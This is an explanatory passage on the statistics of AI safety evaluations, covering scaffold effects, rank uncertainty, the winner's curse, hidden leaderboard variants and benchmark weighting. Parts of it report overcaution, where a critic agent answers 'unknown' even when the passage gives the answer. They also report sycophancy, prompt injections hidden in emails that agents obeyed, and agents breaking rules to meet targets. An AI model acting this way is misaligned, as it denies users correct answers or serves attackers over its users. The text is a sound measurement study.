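The multi-agent setup scored lower on BBQ because of excessive caution. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage gives the answer, and rose slightly on ambiguous questions. A second experiment suggests that the critic's instructions matter more than the extra calls. A chain of calls with neutral instructions changed each model's BBQ score by less than four points. The same chain with instructions to search aggressively for bias lowered scores by 2.3 (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral), mostly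 because models answered "unknown" when the passage gave the answer. Gringras had registered a plan to use new questions in this experiment but reused 600 from the main study and did not run the registered tests, so the October version calls it descriptive.

Averaging across models hid even larger differences. The next table gives the share of non-sycophantic answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (pp) |
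|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Opus led Llama by 38 points under direct use and by only 2.4 under map-reduce. A buyer who saw only the average would conclude that map-reduce makes no difference to sycophancy, which is wrong for both models.

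Unreadable answers may explain part of Opus's drop in score. Across the three multiple-choice benchmarks, 5.7% of its map-reduce answers were unreadable, compared with 0.3% under direct use. Excluding unreadable answers reduces its overall drop on those benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

Gringras also looked for a cause in the sub-questions. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama's, and answers were more often sycophantic when the sub-questions repeated these details (74.6% against 60.3%). But DeepSeek repeated them most often and lost only 4.2 points. The analysis was exploratory and can't show that the repetition caused the sycophancy.

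### The missing answer options

Map-reduce did the most damage on TruthfulQA and BBQ, both multiple-choice tests. Gringras traced the text passing through the scaffold in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions contained answer options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions sent to workers did. The workers answered open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had never seen.

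To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and ran five models on 200 questions. Opus had given 189 safe answers under direct use and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 29 of the 32 lost answers (91%). DeepSeek recovered 66% of its loss, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama none. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of seeing the options.

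The loss also depends on how a developer builds the scaffold. On 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's score by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, which also showed each worker the original question, lowered it by only four. The 7.3-point loss is therefore a result about one implementation of map-reduce.

### The same questions in two formats

The missing options led Gringras to ask how much the answer format affects scores in general. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data.

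| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The question format changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led on multiple-choice questions, with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus led on open-ended questions, with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

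These gaps combine the effects of changing the answer format and changing the scoring method. A program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, whereas a language-model judge scored the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could create a gap even if the model responded the same way in both formats. In a February post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras argued that the two controls made this unlikely, because a lenient judge would have raised the controls' scores too. But the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on general knowledge. The October version acknowledges that the controls do not rule this out.

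Some of the gaps are also imprecise. The control has only ten questions, so its interval runs from −16 to +15 points. If TruthfulQA's 30 questions vary as much, its margin is about nine points either way, and the 5.7-point gap could be due to chance.

### Why the two specification curves disagree

The registered plan listed 29 analysis choices, from the judge model to how many times the criticized model could revise its answer. The primary specification curve varied three of them: which benchmarks to include (three options), which models to include (three) and whether to keep unreadable answers (two). Each of the 18 resulting specifications compared three scaffolds with direct use, for 54 results in total. The map-reduce scaffold significantly lowered safety in all 18 specifications. An exploratory curve varied nine choices across five models, in 384 specifications.

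On the exploratory curve, the multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety in 74.2% of specifications, although the main estimate is a loss of 0.8 points. The paper doesn't explain this conflict, but the separate benchmark results suggest that it comes from BBQ. The scaffold lost 7.6 points on BBQ, gained 4.1 on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy, and lost 0.5 on the refusal benchmark. Without BBQ, the average becomes a gain of about two points. Keeping only the ambiguous questions in BBQ, which is one of the 29 listed choices, has almost the same effect, because the critic's excessive caution doesn't lower scores on those questions.

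The choice of models may contribute as well. Leaving out Mistral, for example, would shrink the average loss from 0.8 points to about 0.2.

All 18 primary specifications include BBQ, so the primary curve could not have revealed this. The 74.2% also doesn't count as support for the multi-agent scaffold, because the 384 specifications are only a selection of those possible, and nine choices with two options each would already make 512. Any specifications that count only BBQ's ambiguous questions also belong in a separate set. Reporting the BBQ loss and the TruthfulQA gain separately would be more useful than reporting either average.

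### Scoring errors that looked like findings

Results on the refusal benchmark depended heavily on the scoring rule. Gringras compared the registered judge with a keyword scorer on 11,622 responses. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The keyword scorer often misclassified long, explained refusals as partial compliance. Scaffolds tend to produce long responses, so these errors would have affected scaffolds and direct use unequally. Using the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings that Gringras checked.

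Two programming errors also produced striking results in a side test of commercial agent toolkits. The first counted the word "I", as in "I can determine that", as a choice of option I. This created most of a 48-point gap between two toolkits, because one returned single letters and the other returned prose. The other error left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model ever chose "unknown", and the toolkits appeared to make models severely biased. Gringras found both errors by reading individual responses next to their scores.

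### What changed between February and October

| Result | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between formats on BBQ | 16.2 pp | 4.8 pp |
| Non-sycophantic answers, direct use | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| Effect of ReAct on sycophancy score | At least +2.1 pp | +0.3 pp |
| Reliability of a combined safety score | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |

The BBQ gap shrank because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. The open-ended score stayed at 99.2%, and no other benchmark's scores in the format study changed. This pattern suggests a correction to how the program scored BBQ's multiple-choice answers, but the deviation log has no entry for it. Because the revision removes 70% of a headline effect, it needs an explanation beside the new number.

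Both sycophancy changes come mainly from removing the 2,000 responses from the wrong Gemini model. Only 6.0% of that model's answers under direct use were non-sycophantic, which pulled down the average.

The primary specification curve changed too. Its first version treated all responses as independent, although each question appeared under direct use and under every scaffold. Correcting the standard errors for this left the estimated effects unchanged, but 13 of the 54 results went from non-significant to significant. Eleven of these were losses under ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold, and two were gains under ReAct. Allowing for repeated questions often makes standard errors larger, but here it mostly made them smaller because the same questions were compared across conditions.

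Gringras also weakened two claims. The February post called the format study confirmatory, but the October version calls it exploratory because the main results had inspired it. The post also concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding", partly because a scaffold in the format study had almost no effect once the format was fixed. That scaffold showed every worker the whole question, unlike the main study's map-reduce scaffold, and the October version no longer uses its result to explain the 7.3-point loss.

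### Whether one safety score can rank the models

The reliability figure in the table is a generalizability coefficient, G. It estimates how much of the variation in models' average scores reflects consistent differences between them, as opposed to strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks. In its simplest form,

G = M / (M + I/k),

where M is the variance between models in overall safety, I is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, and k is the number of benchmarks. A G of 1 means that the average would rank the models the same way on any similar set of benchmarks. A G of 0 means that it reveals nothing about how they would rank on others.

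By this formula, a G of 0.251 from four benchmarks implies that I is about 12 times as large as M. Reaching a G of 0.8 would take about 48 benchmarks of the same kind. However, the estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only six models and four benchmarks, and its interval includes values from useless to very good.

G was zero before the October exclusions and 0.251 after them. The mislabelled Gemini responses probably account for much of the difference, because the analysis treated two models as one very inconsistent model. Gemini 3 Pro ranked second of the six models on the other three benchmarks combined, but the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro put it last on sycophancy.

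The February post concluded from the G estimate of zero that rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks. Even a true G of zero would mean the rankings were unrelated, not reversed, and the interval already reached 0.752. The October version claims only that the evidence does not justify basing a release decision on one combined score.

Removing the incorrect data also made the overall scores harder to compare. A February policy brief on *Safety Under Scaffolding* gave Gemini a direct score of 79.2%. In October its score was 89.6%, the highest of the six models, ahead of Opus at 85.2%. But Gemini's average now covers only three benchmarks and leaves out sycophancy, where every model scores lowest. Opus scores about 94% on the same three benchmarks.

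The October version also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. The benchmark figure mostly reflects differences in difficulty. Under direct use, the average score is 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. A hard benchmark can lower every model's score without changing how the models rank, so the 15.1% is not evidence that the choice of benchmark changes which model looks safest.

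### One author, one pipeline and mostly quiz questions

Gringras worked alone and built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Excluding Opus reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding does not depend on Opus. Excluding Opus doesn't test whether its scores are too high, though. Prompts and answer-reading rules developed with Opus may suit its style, and an inflated direct score would also exaggerate its loss under map-reduce. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, which could help or hurt Opus. Gringras has published the code and asks for an independent team to replicate the study with a pipeline built using a different model.

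The scoring checks relied on other language models. GPT-5.2 rescored a sample of 200 responses and agreed with the original labels on 90% of those it could score, but on the refusal benchmark kappa was only 0.49. Gringras acknowledges that a blinded human check would be stronger evidence. All the models are versions from February 2026, and later ones may handle split questions better.

The largest limitation is that the benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but do not test whether a model would deceive its developers or help with a serious cyberattack. Only 125 of the 2,617 prompts are requests that a model should refuse, so most of the "unsafe" responses are wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The sycophancy score also counts agreement with the user as sycophantic even when the model would have given the same answer without knowing the user's view.

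Even the refusal score can hide a loss of safety, because three-quarters of its prompts are harmless and a model that refuses less can score higher. Under map-reduce, the share of harmless requests that GPT-5.2 refused fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, a real improvement. But the share of unsafe requests that Llama refused also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, or about 14 fewer of the 125.

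## Turning scores into a ranking

Most comparative evaluations end with a ranked list. The order can be wrong even when every score is sound, because a model's rank depends on random error in the other models' scores as well as its own.

### Why ranks are less certain than scores

Extra prompts make a score more precise, but they don't settle the order of two equally safe models. Either model is equally likely to come out ahead, whether the team uses 350 prompts or 350,000. Errors also affect a ranking more when the scores are close together. If ten models lie within four percentage points of each other, an error of two points can move a model from the middle to the top, but if they are spread over 40 points, the same error will rarely change a model's place.

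A team can show this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. It tests every pair of models for a difference in safety, with a correction for multiple comparisons. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly safer than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly less safe than it.

Suppose the six models in the earlier grid answer the same 350 jailbreak prompts, and every difference between two models has a standard error of two points. With a Bonferroni correction for the 15 pairs, a gap must exceed 2.94 standard errors, or 5.9 points, to be statistically significant.

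| Model | Harmful-response rate | Significantly safer models | Significantly less safe models | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | None | D, E, F | 1 to 3 |
| B | 24% | None | D, E, F | 1 to 3 |
| C | 27% | None | E, F | 1 to 4 |
| D | 31% | A, B | F | 3 to 5 |
| E | 34% | A, B, C | F | 4 to 5 |
| F | 45% | All five | None | 6 |

If the team repeated the evaluation many times, all six ranges would contain the true ranks in at least 95% of the repetitions. The team can say that F is the least safe and that the safest is A, B or C.

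Some leaderboards group models into tiers, which are easier to read but lose information. C isn't significantly different from B or D, but B is significantly safer than D, so any tier boundary near C is partly arbitrary. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) goes down the list and adds each model to the current tier as long as the rank ranges of all the models in that tier share at least one rank. This rule would put A, B, C and D from the table in one tier because all four could be third, even though A is significantly safer than D. A team that publishes tiers should therefore publish the rank ranges too.

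### The winner's curse

Sorting also distorts the scores at the top and bottom of the list. Suppose ten models all have a true harmful-response rate of 10%, and each answers 200 prompts. The standard error of each rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.12 points. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the model that looks safest will average 10 − 1.54 × 2.12 = 6.7%. (An exact binomial calculation gives 6.9%.) The model that looks least safe will average about 13.3%. The two differ by about 6.5 points, although their true rates are equal. A test that treated them as a pair chosen in advance would give a p-value of about 0.03.

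Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The best score among many is probably partly due to luck, so it overstates how good that model is. The effect is smaller when the models tend to fail on the same prompts, because chance then tends to move their scores together. If the ten scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best score would average 7.7%.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner on fresh prompts. Its new score will average 10%, because luck in the first round has no effect on the second. The team should retest the closest rivals on the same new prompts too. If only the winner were retested, its average of 10% would look worse than the runner-up's original score, which luck lowered to an average of about 7.9%.

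Shrinkage can correct the scores without new data. The earlier formula for pulling noisy cells towards the average also works for whole models, where τ is the standard deviation of their true rates. If τ were 2 points, the winner's 6.7% would become 8.4%. If the models were identical and the team estimated τ as zero, every score would become 10%. Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when all the scores have the same standard error.

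Selective inference instead identifies which true rates would make the winner's score surprising, given that it won. Suppose the winner scored 6.7% and the runner-up 7.9%. The method takes into account that the winner's score had to be below 7.9%. With independent scores and a fixed standard error of 2.12 points, this raises the estimate to about 8.6% and gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 21%, compared with about 2.5% to 10.9% for the ordinary interval. The selective interval is so wide because a narrow win provides little evidence about the winner's true rate.

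Xu and colleagues used a different correction based on resampling. They draw a random set of tasks smaller than the full benchmark, rank the models on it, and record how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on all the tasks. They average this excess over thousands of draws and scale it to the full sample size. The smaller sets matter because an ordinary bootstrap treats tiny observed gaps between models as real, so models with similar scores swap places too rarely.

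On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with results for 173 models, two models shared the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points to this score. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Each of the two leaders could plausibly rank anywhere from first to sixth, and 13 models were in the top tier. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for luck in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and 12 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier.

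To check the method, they chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Their proof assumes groups of exactly equal models, which real models only approximate, but this check doesn't depend on that assumption. None of the benchmarks measures safety, though the arithmetic is the same for harmful-response rates. Under their planning formula, the ten-model example would need about 2,130 prompts per model to reduce the winner's expected gain from luck to one point.

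### Choosing among versions that nobody else sees

The winner's curse is harder to correct when most of the results are hidden. If a developer privately tested 27 equally safe versions of a model with the 200-prompt evaluation and published only the best result, a true rate of 10% would appear as about 6%. Readers would see only one score and would not know that it needed correcting.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A few large companies could test many variants at once and withdraw scores they didn't like. The site also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

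Other policies added to the advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one experiment, training on more of this data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Singh and colleagues recommended banning the withdrawal of scores and setting a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Some of the team worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that their experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

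The site's operators rejected the conclusions. According to The Decoder, they argued that pre-release testing is a legitimate way to find the variant people prefer. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they said that every provider could test several variants, within the system's capacity, and promised to mark retired models clearly. They also said that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as fresh votes arrive.

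The operators are right that fresh votes help, for the same reason that fresh prompts do. Fresh votes help more slowly if the old ones still count. If a variant's first 2,000 votes decided its selection and stay in its score, a tenth of the original bias remains after 20,000 votes in total. Choosing the variant that people prefer can produce a better model, but a score that partly reflects luck should not serve as evidence of how much better it is.

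Outsiders can't correct for hidden variants without knowing how many there were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many a published lead could withstand. If a lead has a one-sided p-value of p on its own, and the variants' leads vary independently, the chance that the best of k variants would show such a lead by luck is

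1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on six capability benchmarks, the top model was 2.61 standard errors ahead of the next (p = 0.0045). This lead stays significant at the 5% level for up to 11 independent variants. With 27 variants, the probability of such a lead arising by chance rises to about 11.5%.

However, variants of one model are rarely independent, and similar variants give a developer fewer effective chances to get a high score by luck. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 variants can be equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Similarity here means the correlation between the variants' final scores, which can be much lower than the correlation between their individual answers. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 across all the answers but only 0.46 for the overall score, because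 a small mathematics benchmark contributed 91% of the score's random error. Resampling whole subjects on the larger benchmark instead of single questions raised the overall-score correlation to 0.92. A company's private variants might have any of these correlations, so Yang and Chen report a curve instead of a single result.

For most of the leaderboard, hidden variants did not affect whether a model's lead over the next one down was significant. Of 394 such leads, 391 were not significant even if the developer had tested only one version. Moving up one place is therefore seldom evidence of improvement. Neighbours on a list of 395 models are bound to have close scores, so this does not mean that the first and the two-hundredth are indistinguishable.

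### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to remove from Chatbot Arena to change the leader. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

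The team estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the top two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated every model's strength. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to swap GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview. The paper is inconsistent about which was originally first, but most of its account implies it was the 0125 version. In the two removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

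These votes record which response people preferred and contain no information about safety. The two removed were also the ones whose removal would affect the ranking most, and removing two at random would almost never matter. The result shows that the top two models were practically tied, with or without those two votes.

Rankings from other datasets were more robust. Changing the leader required removing 28 of 29,845 votes on a leaderboard for image questions, and 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's robustness to the experts and the questions. MT-bench also had only six models, which may have left a wider gap between the top two scores.

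The share of data that must be removed to reverse a ranking doesn't show whether the difference is significant, because a large sample can detect a difference that depends on a tiny share of the data. Models A and B disagreed on 49 of 350 jailbreak prompts, and B did worse on seven more prompts than A did. The gap was not significant, and removing eight prompts, or 2.3%, would reverse it. With 50,000 prompts and the same rate of disagreement, a gap of 164 prompts would be significant, but removing only 0.33% of the prompts would reverse it. This check of which prompts to remove is most useful for finding the responses that decide a close result, so that someone can read them for scoring errors.

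### Four benchmarks for the safety of agents

Different safety benchmarks can produce different orders even without errors or luck. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 12 models on four tests of agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions:

- AgentHarm measures how often an agent carries out a harmful task at the user's request (50 tasks).
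- AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads, such as emails, and measures how often the agent follows them (50 cases in each of five simulated workspaces).
- InjecAgent tests for the same weakness with different attacks (50 cases).
- ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to reach a performance target (40 scenarios, each in two versions).

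The table gives the percentage of unsafe results, so lower is safer.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 |
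| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied for last on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the least safe on InjecAgent but the second safest on ODCV-Bench.

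Li and colleagues measured the overall agreement with Kendall's W, which extends the comparison of two rankings to any number. For m benchmarks and n models, add up each model's ranks and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)].

W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same rank total. Unrelated rankings from m benchmarks give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete results, and conclude that the rankings were no more alike than random ones.

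This evidence is weaker than it appears because ten of those 11 models tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark separated only one model from the rest. If tied models share the average of their ranks, the published scores give a W of about 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. The result is still not significant, but the gap from the reported figure suggests that the reported figure depends on how the calculation handled ties.

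The samples are also small. On AgentHarm, scores of 4% and 6% are two and three tasks out of 50, so the order of the first five models is mostly chance. Only Grok's last place on that benchmark is clear. With 11 models and four benchmarks, W has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate agreement. A non-significant W therefore does not establish Li and colleagues' suggestion that the benchmarks measure independent aspects of safety.

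The AgentDojo scores deserve a closer look. The attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time, yet InjecAgent's attacks on the same three models never did. Li and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to capable agents following every instruction, including the attacker's. They point out that the rankings in four of AgentDojo's workspaces largely agreed, with Kendall's tau between 0.76 and 0.92. (The fifth agreed less, but only five models completed it.)

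This agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't expose an error common to all the workspaces. The paper calculates the attack success rate as one minus a "security" score. If a higher score actually meant that more attacks succeeded, those three models would move from last to first, and W would rise to about 0.56 (p = 0.01). Reading a few transcripts would show which direction is correct. Until someone does that, the strongest reversals in the table are provisional.

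Even with perfect measurements, the four benchmarks might each rank the models differently, because they cover different risks. A model can refuse a criminal's request and still obey an instruction hidden in an email. A company whose agent reads incoming email should give more weight to the prompt injection tests, and one that lets strangers assign tasks should look first at AgentHarm.

### A ranking that held

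Some safety rankings are stable. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ranked five general-purpose models on content moderation, the task of deciding whether to flag a text as unsafe. Each model judged about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven benchmarks. When Hu repeated the ranking on random subsets, the order stayed the same in 92% of 200 draws with 50 items per benchmark, and in all 200 draws with 100. Leaving out any one benchmark didn't change the order.

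The subsets came from the same items as the full ranking, so these checks overstate how well the order would hold on new items. But the five models scored 0.82, 0.79, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.44 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, and gaps this large can survive a lot of noise. The results were more stable across subsets of items than across prompts. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main type of error reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Similarly, rewording a judge's instructions reversed some close pairs in HarmBench.

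The best moderator also depends on whether false alarms or misses cost more. If a share π of the texts is harmful and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost is

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + πλ × miss rate.

OLMo-2-7B has a false-alarm rate of 9.8% and a miss rate of 54.1%. Gemma-2-9B, which ranked first for accuracy, has rates of 27.2% and 7.5%. When 5% of texts are harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo's weighted error is 0.12 and Gemma's is 0.26, and OLMo is the best of the five models. When half the texts are harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Gemma's weighted error is 0.51 and OLMo's is 2.75, and OLMo is the worst. Hu found both rankings in the same data, because the order depends on the user's priorities.

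### How the weights choose the winner

Averaging over harm categories involves the same kind of decision. Suppose three models have these harmful-response rates, measured on enough prompts that sampling error is negligible.

| | Model K | Model L | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Cybercrime | 12% | 6% | 14% |
| Chemical weapons | 8% | 11% | 2% |
| Average with equal weights | **8.0%** | 9.0% | 10.7% |
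| Average with 60% on cybercrime, 20% on each other | 9.6% | **7.8%** | 12.0% |
| Average with 70% on chemical weapons, 20% on cybercrime, 10% on harassment | 8.4% | 9.9% | **5.8%** |

Each model is the safest under one set of weights. Equal weights are no more neutral than the others, because a one-point rise in help with chemical weapons then counts the same as a one-point rise in harassment. Averaging over prompts also sets weights, usually without anyone deciding on them. In HarmBench, for example, copyright has four times as many prompts as harassment, so it gets four times the weight.

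More data can't settle which weights are right, but a team can show which weights would change the ranking. If harassment and cybercrime share the remaining weight equally, K ranks above M unless chemical weapons receive more than 54% of the weight. A reader can then decide whether chemical weapons deserve that much. The team's own weights belong in its registered plan.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the weighting of scores matters for real models. It scored 121 models in nine areas, including jailbreak resistance, privacy and unnecessary refusals. With equal weights, the top four were GPT-5 (81.8 out of 100), Gemini 3 (80.6), and Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5 (both 80.0). Some of these labels are misleading, because "GPT-5" was GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" was Claude Haiku 4.5, and "Gemini 3" was a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

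They then drew 10,000 random sets of weights and ranked the models again under each. Kendall's tau with the original ranking averaged 0.775, which means about 11% of pairs changed order. One of the original top four came first in 82% of the draws, but eight models came first at least once. Changing the weights reordered models within the broad groups but left the groups intact.

Weights designed for particular uses had a larger effect on the top 15 models. Under six sets of priorities, four different models came first: Claude-4.5 for healthcare, Gemini 3 for customer service, GPT-4o for research, and GPT-5 for the other three. GPT-4o fell to 14th for writing code. Tau between pairs of these rankings averaged only 0.455, partly because the top 15 models were already close together. All these comparisons leave out sampling error, which would add uncertainty.

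GPT-5 would rank above Gemma3-1B under any weights, because it scores higher in all nine areas of the extended results that Deniz and colleagues published. It also scores higher than Claude-4.5 in six areas, but lower in jailbreak resistance, privacy and safety alignment. A buyer whose main concern is one of those three would have good reason to choose Claude-4.5, even though it ranks joint third.

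## Checking a published comparison

Readers of a published comparison usually have a table of scores, a description of the method and little else. That is often enough to judge how much of the headline to believe. They can take seven steps, in this order:

1. Find the exact claim: which models and versions, on which prompts, under which scoring rule.
2. Count the comparisons that could have supplied it.
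3. Look for prompts, judges, models or runs that the evaluators tried and did not report.
4. Recompute an interval from the printed rates.
5. Ask what another judge or answer format would do.
6. Look for data that would let someone rescore the responses.
7. Write down the weaker claim that survives.

Finding the exact claim takes some care because headlines rarely define their terms. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on evaluations somebody built. Metric names may be ambiguous too. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, lists one refusal rate that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and another that penalises them for refusing harmless ones.

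### Twenty models in ten domains

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras tested 20 commercial models between 21 May and 9 June 2025 on ten domains of harm, including misinformation and self-harm. Contreras wrote a short policy for each domain, and software from Contreras's company, Aymara, generated 25 prompts per policy and judged every response safe or unsafe. A model's score is the percentage of its responses judged safe, averaged over the ten domains. Scores range from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Command R.

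Twenty models form 190 pairs, or 1,900 comparisons if you compare them in each domain separately. Contreras tested the 190 pairs on the models' overall averages, corrected for multiple comparisons, and found no significant difference between any two models.

Each cell has only 20 to 25 prompts after exclusions, too few to support strong conclusions. On privacy and impersonation, the best model gave 10 safe responses out of 22 and the median model gave 5. Fisher's exact test gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.20 for that difference. With a Bonferroni correction for all 1,900 comparisons, a model with no unsafe responses to 22 prompts would differ significantly only from a model with at least 13 unsafe responses. Twelve models scored 100% on misinformation, but 22 safe responses out of 22 are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 12.7%.

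Contreras's main exclusion was 24 prompts on which a second AI system found that the judge had applied a policy inconsistently. The paper lists them all. One asked for the text of *War and Peace*, which is long out of copyright, so dropping it was sensible. But Contreras dropped the prompts after the models had responded, and a reader can calculate how much that could have changed the results. Even if Haiku had failed all 24 prompts and Command R had passed them all, Haiku would still lead by about 21 points. The top six models are only 3.1 points apart, so their order could easily have changed.

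The paper gives less detail about how Contreras developed the prompts. In three domains (hate speech, copyright and sexual content), Contreras gave the software hand-written examples to make its prompts adversarial enough. The paper does not report how the models scored on the default prompts in those domains.

### Why the test found no differences

Contreras used analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. The ratio of the two, F, was 1.68 for models (p = 0.04), which suggests some difference among the 20 models. Tukey's test, which compares every pair and corrects for the number of comparisons, then showed no significant difference between any two models.

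The test used each model's ten domain averages as its data. These averages vary widely within every model, with a mean score of 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. The test treated this variation as noise, even though all the models faced the same domains. Ignoring the shared domains wastes information, just as an unpaired test does on shared prompts.

The published figures are enough to redo the calculation. The 200 cells have a standard deviation of 26.0 points, and F for domains was 37.37. Together with the F for models, these figures imply that domains account for 64% of the variation, models for 15%, and everything else for 21%. Dividing each share by its degrees of freedom gives

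F = (15/19) / (85/180) ≈ 1.7 when domain differences count as noise, and

F = (15/19) / (21/171) ≈ 6.4 when they do not.

| | Domain differences as noise | Domain differences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 25 pp | 13 pp |
| F for models | 1.68 | 6.4 |
| Gap that Tukey's test requires | About 40 pp | About 21 pp |
| Pairs significantly different | 0 of 190 | About 30 of 190 |

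The largest gap in the grid is 34 points, so no pair could have passed the original test. Contreras attributes the result to the small sample of ten domain scores per model and expects a larger evaluation to find differences. More data would help, but the existing data were already enough to show differences.

This reanalysis is also a choice made after seeing the results. It is well justified because the shared domains were part of the design and an F of 6.4 is far above the usual threshold. The 21-point figure is approximate because scores near 100% vary less than scores in the middle.

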